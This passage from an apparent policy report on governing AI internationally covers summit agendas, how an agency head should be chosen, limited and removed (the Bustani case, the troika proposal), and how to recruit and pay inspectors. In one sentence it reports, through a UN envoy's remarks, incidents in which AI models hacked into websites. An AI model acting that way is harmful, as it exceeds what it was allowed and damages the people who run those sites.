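A formal troika for the Paris summit would have consisted of South Korea, France and India. Britain would already have left. France and India chaired the summit anyway, so the troika would have added only South Korea, which would have been outnumbered by two governments that wanted a broader agenda. South Korea might have kept the thresholds as a side project, but it could hardly have turned Paris back into a safety summit. The Oxford Martin plan would also have left the host with the final say over what its summit produced.

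### What the hosts wanted

A simpler explanation is that each host used the summit for its own purposes. Velasco and colleagues thought each meeting's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities, and the Swiss papers support this. They describe the Paris summit as partly a way to present France as an innovative technology centre. Their list of aims for Geneva starts with demonstrating Swiss excellence in AI and includes protecting the city's position against UN headquarters in New York and rival cities in the Gulf.

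The draft budget from December 2025 fits those aims. It sets aside CHF 575,000 for communication and visibility, and CHF 85,000 for the working groups that would prepare the substance before the summit. Those figures don't include the time of officials, who probably do most of the work on substance. But under a sponsorship offer in the same file, companies that pay at least CHF 250,000 get a place on a panel in the official programme. A host that has to raise money from the industry has some reason to choose subjects the industry likes.

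Governments that volunteer to host are also unlikely to be a random sample, because few will spend millions to carry out someone else's agenda. By the Swiss estimate, Britain spent about CHF 43 million on the Bletchley summit, and France spent €13 million on the Paris summit, excluding security. Switzerland plans to spend about CHF 5 million by inviting ministers and combining the event with the ITU's annual AI conference.

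The timing also supports this explanation. France had settled its five workstreams before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the broad agenda wasn't a response to the new American government.

But hosts' preferences don't explain everything. France and India both moved towards innovation and national industry, and Switzerland's first plans leaned the same way. If each had followed only its own preferences, at least one of these later hosts might have gone back to safety, which suggests that some shared pressure was influencing them all.

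### The change in politics

The wider political climate is the obvious candidate explanation. Alanoca and Okolo describe a Paris summit overshadowed by Trump's first months in office, deregulation and hostility to talk of safety. *Do AI summits work?* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that by early 2026 global cooperation on governing AI had never been harder. American and Chinese developers were racing each other, the United States had not backed the *International AI Safety Report*, and safety had to compete with promises to spread ever more powerful systems. Money mattered too, because hosts do not want to frighten investors away. India announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges around its summit.

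Politics explains why nobody returned the summit series to safety after Paris better than the hosts' preferences do. Restoring that focus in Delhi would have meant asking for commitments that Washington opposed and that companies no longer felt pressure to make. Politics explains less about the Paris agenda, which France had planned when the political climate was more favourable to safety.

Events since then provide a modest check. The UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI* that concern has risen again, partly because of incidents in which AI models hacked into websites. If politics matters, the Swiss plans should have shifted towards safety without a change of host or a new troika.

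Switzerland's plans for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva have changed to some extent. In February 2026 the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider said that Switzerland had not yet decided on the focus, though the summit would have "a Swiss flavour", and he listed many existing forums to build on (Schneider, 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). After the government had set its two priorities, members of all six parliamentary groups filed a motion asking it to put global AI risks at the centre, with more money and results that others could check. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reported that Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, wanted to present Switzerland as a place for research and innovation, with minimal regulation. By November the government was asking parliament to accept the motion. Gerhard Andrey, one of the members behind it, wrote in Inside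 IT's *Parldigi direkt* that ministers had hesitated at first but then wanted more.

Andrey is not a neutral observer of his own motion, and the official theme is still "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Even so, the episode suggests that political pressure reaches a summit through the host, and that a host answerable to a parliament can change its mind. Politics and hosts' preferences are therefore not really competing explanations. On present evidence, the French government's choices best explain the change in Paris, and the political climate best explains why it lasted. The lack of a formal troika probably made it easier to drop the thresholds, but it is the weakest explanation for the change overall.

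### Why the summits can't settle the question

That ranking is a judgement, because a fair test would need two sets of summits with similar hosts in similar years, one with a formal troika and one without. There is only one set, and in three of its five handovers one of the two hosts helped, or will help, with the other's summit. Britain helped in Seoul, India helped in Paris, and the Emirates will help in Geneva. The hosts chose these partners themselves, so they may have chosen governments that already agreed with them. In that case, a smooth handover from Paris to Delhi would be stronger evidence that France and India already agreed than that co-chairing works.

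A formal troika might also have changed who hosted. A government that wanted a showcase might not have volunteered if it had to share the planning with two others for three years, and a more patient government might have hosted instead. Or no government might have volunteered, and the series could have ended after Seoul with its purpose unchanged but nothing achieved. The existing record doesn't show which would have happened.

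Evidence from older bodies is also inconclusive, because other changes obscure the effects of their leadership rules. The G20 added its troika in 2002, but it became a leaders' forum in 2008, which changed its agenda far more than any rule about chairs could have. The EU changed its leadership and much of the rest of its constitution on the same day.

The handover from Geneva to the Emirates will provide a little more evidence. If companies and governments make specific safety promises in Geneva, anyone can check in 2028 whether the Emirates ask them if they kept those promises. A clear failure to ask would count against relying on co-chairs to preserve a body's purpose. If the Emirates do ask, the result would be harder to interpret, because by then they might have wanted to ask anyway.

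## How should a single head be chosen, limited and removed?

Whatever governments decide about the chair, someone has to run the office every day and sign what it publishes. Most international bodies give this work to one person, the executive head. The classic objection is that no single person can be fair to rival governments, and the Soviet Union tried to act on this objection in 1960.

### One head or three

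On 23 September 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked the UN General Assembly to replace the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the communist, Western and independent countries. Dag Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General, was sitting behind him, according to InDepthNews' *Flashback to the Historic 15th UN General Assembly Session*. The plan became known as the troika, after the Russian three-horse sled.

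Khrushchev explained his reasons in a speech on 3 October, printed in the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960). He said that one man interpreted and carried out every decision of the Assembly and the Security Council, and that no one could do this impartially for three groups of states, so replacing Hammarskjöld with a better man would not solve the problem. He conceded that the West would never trust a communist Secretary-General, and asked why Moscow should trust the West's candidate. He also asked who would command an international force after disarmament, and whether the fate of millions should depend on one man's conscience. The head of an AI agency with emergency powers would raise much the same worry.

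Critics replied that an executive of three would be paralysed. Khrushchev answered that decisions made in the interest of one group were unrealistic, because no group could impose them by force. His argument is fair for decisions about war and peace, but weaker for the hundreds of smaller decisions an office makes. Time's *The Three Horses* reported in 1961 that the three would have to be unanimous, which would give Moscow a veto at every step.

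Suppose each of the three would approve 80 percent of the actions put to them, independently of the others. All three would approve only 51 percent of the actions, while at least two would approve about 90 percent. Majority voting would avoid most of the deadlock, but it would let two blocs outvote the third, which is what Khrushchev wanted to prevent.

Hammarskjöld answered at Oxford in May 1961 without mentioning the troika by name. He defended the idea of neutral action and compared an international official to a judge, who also has opinions but has to keep them out of the verdict. He also pointed out that the UN's founders had considered and rejected a "Cabinet system" in 1945, which would have spread responsibility over several people. They also refused to have governments elect the deputies in the same way as the Secretary-General, because such deputies would answer to the bodies that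 elected them and not to the Secretary-General.

Hammarskjöld's practical argument against an executive made up of three blocs came from experience. In the Congo and elsewhere, members gave him a vague mandate and then couldn't agree on further instructions. Refusing to act until they did would have meant abandoning the task. A three-bloc executive would have brought the same deadlock into the office that was supposed to work in spite of it. He preferred advisory committees of the governments most concerned, including those with opposing political positions. These committees let rival governments advise him without giving them a veto over his decisions.

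Hammarskjöld died in an air crash on 18 September 1961. Within two weeks the Soviet Union proposed a single acting head with three deputies, none of whom would have a veto, the Associated Press reported in *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped*. The next Secretary-General, U Thant of Burma, had attacked the troika as a device to weaken the UN, according to *U Thant*, a chapter published by the UN's information service.

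The G20 and the OSCE use a troika of successive chairs, but only the current chair presides, so a dispute with last year's chair doesn't stop the meeting. The three leaders in Khrushchev's plan, by contrast, would have run the UN secretariat at the same time, each acting for a bloc and able to stop the other two. An AI safety body could have a troika of chairs and still employ a single head.

### How long the head should serve

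A single head needs some protection from the governments that appoint them, and a longer term provides part of it. In 1945 the UN's founders rejected a three-year term because one that short might impair the Secretary-General's independence. A head who wants another term has to keep enough governments happy until the vote.

Suppose the head of an AI testing agency is in the third year of a four-year term when her inspectors find that a developer hid a dangerous result. The developer's home country pays a fifth of the agency's budget and has many allies among the members. Without suppressing the report, she could delay it until after the vote on her second term by asking for one more round of tests, which would seem responsible.

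The table compares four rules for a head who stays eight years in total, assuming members decide on each renewal at the last moment.

| Rule | Years with a renewal still ahead | Longest wait to replace a poor head without dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year contracts with no cap | 8 | 2 years |
| Two-year contracts, capped at eight years | 6 | 2 years |
| Four years, renewable once | 4 | 4 years |
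| A single eight-year term | 0 | 8 years |

A single long term removes the need to please governments before a renewal, but members may have to put up with a bad choice for most of a decade. Knowing this, governments might choose somebody cautious. Short renewable contracts let members replace a bad head sooner, but they give the head a reason to please governments before each renewal. Allowing only one reappointment is a compromise, because the head has that reason in the first term but not in the second.

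The treaty itself should limit how long the head can serve. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW's Director-General four years, renewable for one further term "but not thereafter". The UN limits its Secretary-General to two five-year terms only by custom. Kurt Waldheim tried for a third in 1981, and China had to veto him 16 times, according to Hindustan Times' *End the UNSC control on picking the next UN chief*.

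Rules on terms of office can't stop a head from wanting a different job. Two of the leading candidates to succeed António Guterres as Secretary-General run other UN bodies. Rebeca Grynspan leads the UN's trade agency and Rafael Grossi its nuclear agency. Each needs the consent of the five permanent members of the Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons that matter a great deal to Grossi's present work. This doesn't show that either candidate has softened their work to win support. But the head of an AI agency could hope for a similar promotion, or for a very well-paid job at a company the agency inspects. A two-year ban on working for AI companies after leaving, with some pay during that time, would address the more obvious problem of company jobs, but not the hope of promotion.

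### The removal of José Bustani

A head in a final term does not face renewal, so a government that wants to remove one has to try dismissal. The best-documented example is José Bustani, a Brazilian who became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. Members renewed his appointment by acclamation in May 2000, a year before his first term ended, which committed them to him until May 2005.

Less than two years later, on 28 February 2002, the representative of the United States, a major contributor to the budget, criticised Bustani's management and asked him to resign. He refused. On 21 March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council, inviting him to leave by the end of the month. The motion failed, with 17 members in favour, five against and 18 abstaining. These facts come from *Judgment No. 2232*, which the International Labour Organization's Administrative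 Tribunal, a court for international staff, delivered in July 2003.

The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, where all members have a vote. The US representative accused Bustani of poor financial management, negligence, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani responded to the charges. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

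The voting rules made a larger difference than the shift in opinion against Bustani in the month between the votes. Stanič (2004), a lawyer, explains that removal needed the support of two-thirds of all members in the Council, but only two-thirds of those present and voting in the Conference. An abstention therefore had the same effect as a vote against the motion in the Council, but didn't count in the Conference. The 48 votes for removal were 87 percent of the 55 cast for or against, but less than half of the total including abstentions, so Bustani would have survived the second vote too under the Council's rule.

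In its decision, the Conference cited a "lack of confidence in the present Director-General", which it said put the organisation and the treaty in jeopardy, but it did not adopt any of the specific charges. Bustani told the tribunal that the Conference had bowed to political pressure, including an American threat to withhold contributions. He has said elsewhere that Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors before the 2003 invasion. The OPCW replied that some members already doubted his management in 2000 and had renewed his term only because there was no other candidate, though Bustani pointed out that they found his successor in just two months.

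The tribunal objected to the way the members had dismissed him, so it could leave open who was right about Iraq and about his management.

### What the judgment changed

The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the Director-General was not an ordinary staff member and the Conference's decision was political. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It called the Director-General the organisation's most senior official, and held that ending an international civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the motives are political. The OPCW also said that he should have gone to the internal appeals council first, but the judges noted that the council was set up under his own authority and that his successor would have taken the final decision.

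The tribunal found that the Conference had convened properly but had given "extremely vague" reasons for dismissing Bustani. The judges reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that it would be worthless if members could end it whenever they liked. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal in exceptional cases, but only if the accused could put up an effective defence before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not been able to do.

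The tribunal set the dismissal aside. Bustani hadn't asked for his job back, so it awarded him his lost pay up to May 2005, €5,000 in costs and €50,000 for moral injury. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he planned to give to the OPCW's programme of technical help for developing countries.

The judgment established that the dismissal of a head is open to legal review even when it was decided by a vote of all the members. Lawyers have argued about whether that goes too far. *Casenote*, a commentary on the case, points out that the head of an organisation is both an employee and a political figure, and that the tribunal mostly considered the head as an employee. Governments might reasonably answer that they need to be able to work with the head politically.

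The judgment is a weak deterrent. Three years' salary is a small price for removing an inconvenient official, and the organisation pays it, so all the members share the cost, including those that voted to keep him. *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute* (Kanth, 2026) reports a smaller, more recent award. In February 2026 the same tribunal ordered the World Trade Organization to pay two former deputy heads three months' salary each, after the incoming head had ended their contracts in 2021. Founders who want to prevent a wrongful dismissal, not just compensate for it, have to make members hold the hearing before they vote.

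### What the climate panel adopted

After critics found errors in the 2007 report of the climate panel (IPCC), the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the panel's management. The chair could then serve two terms of about six years each. *Climate change assessments* (2010), the council's report, called 12 years too long "for a field as dynamic and contested as climate change" and recommended limiting the chair to one assessment, the five to seven years it takes to produce a full set of reports. That limit would have forced out the sitting chair, Rajendra Pachauri, according to Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel*.

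The reviewers also wanted a stronger executive head. The chair worked part-time without a salary from the panel, and the Secretary, who ran the office, had less autonomy than the heads of comparable bodies. The reviewers proposed an executive director, elected by the member governments for one assessment. The director would be a senior scientist, equal in standing to the co-chairs who lead the reports and able to speak for the panel. A new executive committee would take urgent decisions between sessions, because the existing informal team lacked authority and people sometimes ignored its decisions. The committee would include three independent members, some from outside climate science.

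Governments adopted the parts of this advice that reduced their control least. A working group's proposal, IPCC (2011), found little support among governments for electing the executive director. The group's members thought that the Secretary's job description already covered most of the functions, and that a deputy and an executive committee would solve more of the problems. In May 2011 the full panel decided that the head of the secretariat would remain an appointed official (IPCC 2011). It created the executive committee without the outsiders and made the head of the secretariat an adviser to it, not a member. The committee still works this way. It held its 137th meeting in December 2025, and IPCC (2026) lists the Secretary among its advisory members.

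The panel limited the chair to one term, though it can allow a second in individual cases. The limit applied only from the next election, so Pachauri could stay. The working group had also suggested electing each new chair six months to a year early, to overlap with the outgoing one, but the panel deferred the proposal.

The panel also put off setting a term limit for the head of its secretariat. Secretaries normally worked on two-year renewable contracts with the World Meteorological Organization, and the working group had suggested a cap of eight or ten years. The panel agreed only to review how it might take part in such decisions. Abdalah Mokssit had led the secretariat for a decade and was about to retire when the panel met in March 2026, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok*.

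This arrangement suits a panel that summarises published research. Scientists write the reports, governments approve the summaries line by line, and the Secretary rarely has to tell a country anything it hasn't already heard from others. The head of a body that tests unreleased AI models would have to do that fairly often.

### Choosing a head by vote or by consensus

Governments that can't easily remove a head will be more careful about whom they appoint, and may fail to appoint anyone. The UN was close to such a failure in early December 2026. The National's *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit* (2026) explains that a candidate for Secretary-General needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* reports that in the tenth informal poll, at the end of November,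 Grynspan had 11 votes in favour and four against, two of them from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had only one permanent member against her, but her eight votes in favour were one short of the nine needed.

Massoud (2026), in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, points out that the UN Charter has no provision for this. Diplomats have speculated that an under-secretary-general might act as caretaker from January. A failure to agree would also matter for AI, because the next Secretary-General will have to take forward work that includes the scientific panel's first findings and several new AI initiatives, according to Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*.

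Under the draft treaty for a superintelligence agency, a candidate would need ten of 15 votes, so Grynspan would have won, though members might have voted differently if they had known their votes would decide the outcome. A veto favours candidates whom no great power opposes. In an AI body, the countries with the leading developers would hold the vetoes, so they would in effect approve the person who investigates their own companies. They would be unlikely to accept someone with a record of blunt findings.

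Yet a head whom the United States or China had opposed from the start might get very little access to the models built in that country. Hammarskjöld reported that the UN's founders accepted a veto over the choice of Secretary-General for a similar reason, because the Secretary-General would deal with peace and security. In return, they insisted that the great powers' unanimous agreement should matter only for the selection, and that the person chosen should afterwards be safe from pressure by any member. An AI body could reasonably try for consensus over a fixed number of rounds and, if that failed, let two-thirds of all members decide. If they couldn't agree either, the deputy would automatically take over for a limited time and be ineligible for the permanent post, so that no government could gain by prolonging the deadlock.

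The UN's recent rules for selecting its Secretary-General are also worth borrowing. Candidates publish a vision statement and disclose who funds their campaigns, and the President of the General Assembly holds webcast dialogues with all of them, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. Candidates to lead an AI body should also disclose shares in AI companies, past employment and any job offers.

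### Announcing a finding against a powerful member

Suppose an AI agency has 50 members and its head reports that a company in the largest contributor's territory has broken the rules. That contributor's government calls a special session and complains about her management style. If members vote in the same proportions as in the Bustani case, about 24 vote to remove her, 4 vote against and 22 abstain. She loses her job under the OPCW Conference's rule. If removal requires two-thirds of all members, her opponents need 34 votes and are ten short. Under that rule, a small country afraid to defend her in public can help her by abstaining.

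A higher threshold is not enough, because members must still be able to remove a head who betrays the organisation, as Joseph Avenol did at the League. The treaty could list the grounds for removal: taking money or instructions from a government or company, hiding or altering results, persistently refusing to carry out duties that the treaty imposes, and being too ill to work. Neither "lack of confidence" nor the content of a finding would be grounds for removal. Judges from outside the organisation would establish the facts, and members would vote only if the judges upheld at least one charge. The head's contract should also name the tribunal that hears disputes, as the UNESCO head's has since 1999, to avoid arguments about jurisdiction.

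These safeguards would take months, and in that time a hostile member could do damage with the accusation alone. If the head is suspended, her deputy should have to publish pending results on the original timetable.

Giving the head less to decide would help even more. If the treaty requires the agency to send every completed inspection report to all members within 30 days, a government gains little by threatening her, because she cannot withhold the report, though she would still have to defend it. With such a rule in place, a single term of about seven years seems best for a body that verifies what companies do, since the head would have time to learn the job and no need to seek votes for another term. An ambitious head could use the long term to build up programmes that nobody asked for, so members should keep control of new programmes through the budget, which they can do without threatening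 her job. For an office that only organises meetings, a four-year term, renewable once, would probably be enough, because its head has few unwelcome findings to announce.

### Co-chairs from rival groups

The governing body is a better place than the secretariat to address Khrushchev's complaint that one person cannot represent rival blocs. The UN's AI panel already has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the climate panel has long paired the leaders of its working groups similarly. Pairs suit this kind of work because there is time for two people to spend a week agreeing on a chapter outline, and because readers from both groups of countries have some reason to trust the result.

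Equal titles don't guarantee equal influence, though. Each pair of co-chairs at the climate panel had a support unit of about five to ten people. One co-chair's country paid for the unit, and by 2010 only developed countries had been willing to do so. The InterAcademy Council's reviewers found that the co-chair whose country housed the unit generally had particularly strong influence. If an AI body had an American and a Chinese co-chair and only one of them brought a staff, the other would mostly be commenting on drafts that staff had written. A common budget should therefore pay for staff for both co-chairs.

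Co-chairs also need a way to settle disagreements. The climate panel's executive committee aims for consensus, but if a matter can't wait, the chair may decide after weighing the members' opinions and must report the decision to the full panel. Rival co-chairs have no one above them to do this, so their rules should require the governing body to vote within a few days on any question they can't resolve. The co-chairs could preside over meetings, agree on the agenda and lead the scientific reports. The single head alone should sign inspection results, because requiring the co-chairs' signatures would let each of the two powers veto findings about its own companies.

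## Can the body recruit people who understand advanced AI?

Whoever signs the inspection results needs staff who can tell whether a model is dangerous, but many people with that skill work for the companies the body would inspect. The body can hire its own staff, including former employees of those companies, or borrow staff from governments and companies.

| Source | Who pays | Skill | Loyalty |
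|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The body | Depends on the pay and on what else the job offers | To the body, though people on short contracts also think about their next employer |
| Secondment from a government | Often the home employer, while the body covers an office, travel and sometimes housing | High if the government has a strong AI institute, which few do | Divided, because the official's career is at home |
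| Recruitment from a company | The body | Current at first | Depends on shares, friendships and plans to return |
| Loan from a company | Usually the company | The most current knowledge of frontier models | Divided, and the other employer is one the body inspects |

Using engineers on loan from companies for inspection work is hard to defend. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues warn in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that conflicts of interest could bias the data that companies choose to share. An engineer on a company's payroll could also bias how the data are interpreted. She could still explain how her employer's system works, as long as she had no say in whether it passed inspection.

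### What an international body could pay

UN pay for experienced staff is better than many engineers probably expect. The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) sets a net base salary for each grade and adds a percentage for the local cost of living. For P-4, a grade that usually requires about seven years' experience, the base is $86,027 to $108,485, according to ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *Post adjustment classification memo for May 2026* (Pagan, 2026) lists a supplement of 79.6 percent for the United Kingdom. A P-4 specialist in London would therefore take home about $154,500 to $194,800 a year, normally free of national income tax.

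Two employers in London have advertised similar research jobs in AI safety. The AI Security Institute sought people to attack the safeguards on frontier models, with most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, in *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement that closed on 30 September 2026. In January 2026 Anthropic was offering £250,000 to £270,000 for a research engineer or scientist to stress-test safety methods. By about May the range in its advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* was £260,000 to £370,000.

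The table puts these figures on the same basis, assuming an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound and British income tax and national insurance at 2026–27 rates. It excludes pensions and family allowances.

| Job in London | Published pay, 2026 | Take-home pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, research engineer or scientist | £65,000–145,000 | £48,000–89,000 |
| UN specialist, grade P-3 | $71,335–92,127 plus 79.6% | £95,000–123,000 |
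| UN specialist, grade P-4 | $86,027–108,485 plus 79.6% | £114,000–144,000 |
| UN senior specialist, grade P-5 | $103,165–126,441 plus 79.6% | £137,000–168,000 |
| Anthropic, research engineer or scientist | £260,000–370,000 | £150,000–208,000, plus equity |

On these assumptions, even a P-3 would take home more than the best-paid researcher in the institute's advertisement. A P-4 would earn about £35,000 to £64,000 less than the person at Anthropic, before counting equity, which could be worth a great deal. The gap is wider for people who could build models instead of testing them, since the salary for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* role goes up to £630,000.

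UN grades also depend heavily on years of experience, which is a disadvantage in a field where some of the best people are young. A brilliant 26-year-old would probably start at P-2, earning about £75,000 to £99,000 after tax. The ICSC compares UN pay with US federal civil service pay, not with pay at technology companies. In February 2026 it set New York's supplement at 75.6 percent, rather than the 79.3 percent that living costs justified, to keep UN pay within 117 percent of the US federal level. It reduced other cities' supplements in proportion.

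The General Assembly had asked for recommendations on this margin in 2026, including its effect on attracting and keeping staff, according to FICSA's *Resolution from the UNGA on the Common System*. But FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* reported that in July the commission chose to study the matter until 2028 and freeze net pay in New York in the meantime. FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations, has an interest in higher pay, but the freeze is a matter of record.

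A body outside the UN system could set its own pay scale, or copy the way the UK institute gets around civil service pay limits. The institute's top-level researchers receive a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The founders could afford to pay an extra £60,000 a year to each of the 24 people needed to test 40 models. This would cost £1.44 million a year, a few percent of the budget of a body that verifies what companies do, though other staff, such as lawyers, might resent it.

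### Why people join the UK institute

The UK institute has recruited well while paying much less than AI companies. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead what became the institute, its parent department had one AI researcher. Almost a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its research director came from Google DeepMind, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team.

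Judging by the institute's advertisements, people accept the lower pay because they can work on models before release, use plenty of computing power, publish their results and advise people close to the prime minister. An international body could offer computing power and publication if its members paid for them. Early access to models would be harder to offer because, as Adan and colleagues pointed out, companies may be less willing to agree to voluntary tests if the testers will share the results more widely. Without that access, a good engineer would have much less reason to give up a company salary. A treaty that obliges companies to open their models to the body would therefore help with recruitment as well as inspection.

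Araujo and colleagues reported critics' concern that the first institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. The red team shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sometimes works alongside their staff. This helps companies fix weaknesses quickly, but it also introduces testers to possible future employers. The British government can decide for itself whether to accept the risk to impartiality. In an international body, the many members without a leading AI company would probably be warier of it.

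### Lent officials at the Basel Committee and the FSB

Bank regulators lend staff to a shared secretariat, apparently without much trouble. According to the Basel Committee's *Charter*, the secretariat's professional staff are "mostly on temporary secondment" from the committee's members. The Secretary General typically serves three years, with a possible extension.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) also draws most of its staff from member authorities, but the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) employs and pays nearly all of them. Other organisations funded an average of 1.2 of the 38 staff in 2025–26, according to the FSB's *Annual Financial Report* (2026). This gives staff some protection, because a central bank that dislikes an official's analysis can't stop her salary, although she may still want to return to the bank one day.

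In an ordinary secondment, the home employer keeps more control and the host pays less. The BIS has offered secondees to its Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, a living allowance, furnished housing, health insurance and flights, while their home employers kept paying their full salaries. The FSB's staff cost about CHF 363,000 each in 2025–26, so a body that paid only for such benefits could save a lot.

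Secondment suits banking because many central banks and supervisors already employ people who understand the subject. Secondees also usually return to a public authority rather than a bank, and the Basel Committee's standards have no legal force. An AI inspectorate, by contrast, would accuse particular companies, and only a few governments employ people who can test a frontier model. Most of its seconded testers would come from those governments, some of which host the companies being tested.

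### Why the UN sent its lent staff home

The UN had a similar imbalance in the 1990s. Its new tasks grew faster than its budget, and managers filled the gaps with staff whom governments lent for free. By October 1996 the UN had more than 400 of these "gratis personnel", including 141 military officers in peacekeeping, 112 people at the commission disarming Iraq, and 87 at the war crimes tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The Secretary-General admitted that some activities could not continue without them.

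About 80 percent of the staff lent to the UN by governments came from developed countries, according to the United Nations (1997). They remained employees of their governments, so they were not bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars staff from taking outside instructions, although many signed undertakings with similar duties. The UN mostly accepted whomever a government nominated, without checking the person's experience. Conrad Mselle, who chaired the UN's advisory committee on budgets, warned that the practice could in the long run distort the equality of member states. China objected that the practice upset the geographical balance in peacekeeping, according to a United Nations meeting record.

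These people also cost the UN money. It spent about $17,900 a year supporting each officer at headquarters, plus $12,800 at the start on furniture, computers and office alterations. Counting travel, this came to about a third of what the officers cost their own governments. The UN asked donors for a 13 percent surcharge, but some refused, arguing that the UN was already gaining expertise and saving money.

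On 15 September 1997 the General Assembly restricted the use of gratis personnel, staff whom governments lend free of charge, to two situations (United Nations, 1997). Governments could lend specialists for a limited time if the UN lacked their skills, or provide urgent help with a new or expanded task until members decided on its budget. *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (United Nations, 1997) counted 204 affected staff that November, 130 of them in peacekeeping. The Secretary-General warned that removing them all at once would seriously jeopardise peacekeeping work, and planned to ask members for paid posts to replace some of them.

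According to the United Nations (1999), all but one of the people the Assembly wanted removed had left by 28 February 1999. This was a little easier because the emergency relief office had reclassified its technical helpers into a category the restriction didn't cover.

The commission in Iraq is the most relevant case for AI, because its staff inspected weapons sites. After press reports that American intelligence had used it for spying, the Security Council replaced it in December 1999 with a body whose staff were UN officials bound by Article 100. An AI agency would probably need staff on loan in its first year, before members had approved a full budget. The Assembly's two exceptions would allow this, and the founders could also set an end date for each loan and apply Hammarskjöld's rough ceiling of a third of the staff.

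### What the safeguards cost

Requiring staff to disclose their interests is the simplest safeguard, but it reveals conflicts of interest without removing them. An inspector who left an AI company with shares worth $2 million would lose $100,000, more than half a year's take-home pay at P-4, if her critical report lowered the share price by 5 percent. She could also profit from a harsh report on a competitor. The body would have to make her sell the shares or keep her off tests of either company, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly.

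A waiting period before joining keeps out people with recent loyalties to a company, but it also keeps out recent knowledge, which goes out of date quickly in AI. The body would waste less of that knowledge if it hired people straight from a company and barred them from testing that company's models for two years.

For two years after leaving, inspectors could be barred from working for any company they had inspected. Few good candidates would accept that without pay. If the body paid them half their salary during the ban, each departure would cost it a year's salary. This would add about 14 percent to the salary bill if inspectors stayed seven years, and 25 percent if they stayed four.

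Limits on nationality reassure governments that no country controls the office, though they sometimes exclude the best candidate. The UN's scientific panel on AI has such a limit. In 1997, the UN applied geographical distribution to only about 2,700 of its own staff posts. Algeria and Germany wanted the committee to consider including more posts, while the United States opposed any increase.

Security clearance is the hardest of these safeguards to organise internationally. In Britain, the lower levels usually require at least two years' recent residence and the highest at least ten, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*. The institute can still hire technical staff of almost any nationality, because some jobs need no such clearance. But an institute advertisement for work on chemical and biological risks, reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, describes the highest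 level as "largely restricted to UK nationals".

An international body would have to rely on governments' vetting, whose residence rules would exclude researchers who move often. Someone who studied in India, took a doctorate in Canada and then worked in London might not have lived anywhere long enough to qualify. The body could reduce the number of people who need high clearance by examining the most sensitive material only in a few secure rooms outside the main office.

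### How the rules combine in an office of 15

Each rule looks reasonable alone, but together they can empty a shortlist. Suppose, using invented figures, that an office of 15 has six technical posts and a limit of two staff per country, and that 240 suitable people worldwide might be interested. Two-thirds are ruled out because they have worked for a leading developer in the past two years. Half of the rest could get clearance, and a quarter of those would accept the pay, which leaves ten people. Five are American, three are British, and the other two each come from a different country, so the office could hire at most six of them.

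| Candidates left after each rule | Two-year wait before joining | No wait, but no tests of a former employer |
|---|---|---|
| Interested and suitable | 240 | 240 |
| Meet the rule on company work | 80 | 240 |
| Can get clearance | 40 | 120 |
| Accept the pay | 10 | 30 |
| Most the office could hire under the national limit | 6 | 10 |

With the waiting period, the office could fill its six posts only by hiring two Americans, two Britons and both of the others. If either of the others refused, a post would stay empty. If the executive head were American, only one American tester could join, and the office would be one person short from the start. An office of 500 with the same proportional limit could hire 66 Americans, so a single appointment would make little difference.

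Keeping people off particular tests can leave an office with too few testers. If a test takes four specialists and Americans may not test American companies, an office with six testers, two of them American, has exactly four people who can test an American developer. If one of those four is also excluded because they used to work for the developer, the office can't do the test alone.

A small office should therefore apply most of its rules to particular tasks rather than to employment as a whole. It could also count nationality separately for senior and technical posts, so that the choice of head didn't determine who could test models. It would still sometimes need outside help.

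### Outside experts and a neutral core

Opponents of strict rules argue that they leave a body with impeccable staff who don't understand what they are inspecting. Given the invented numbers above, this is a real danger for a small office. A common reply is that the permanent staff need only be a neutral core, because outside experts can do the technical work. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, shows how this arrangement can work.

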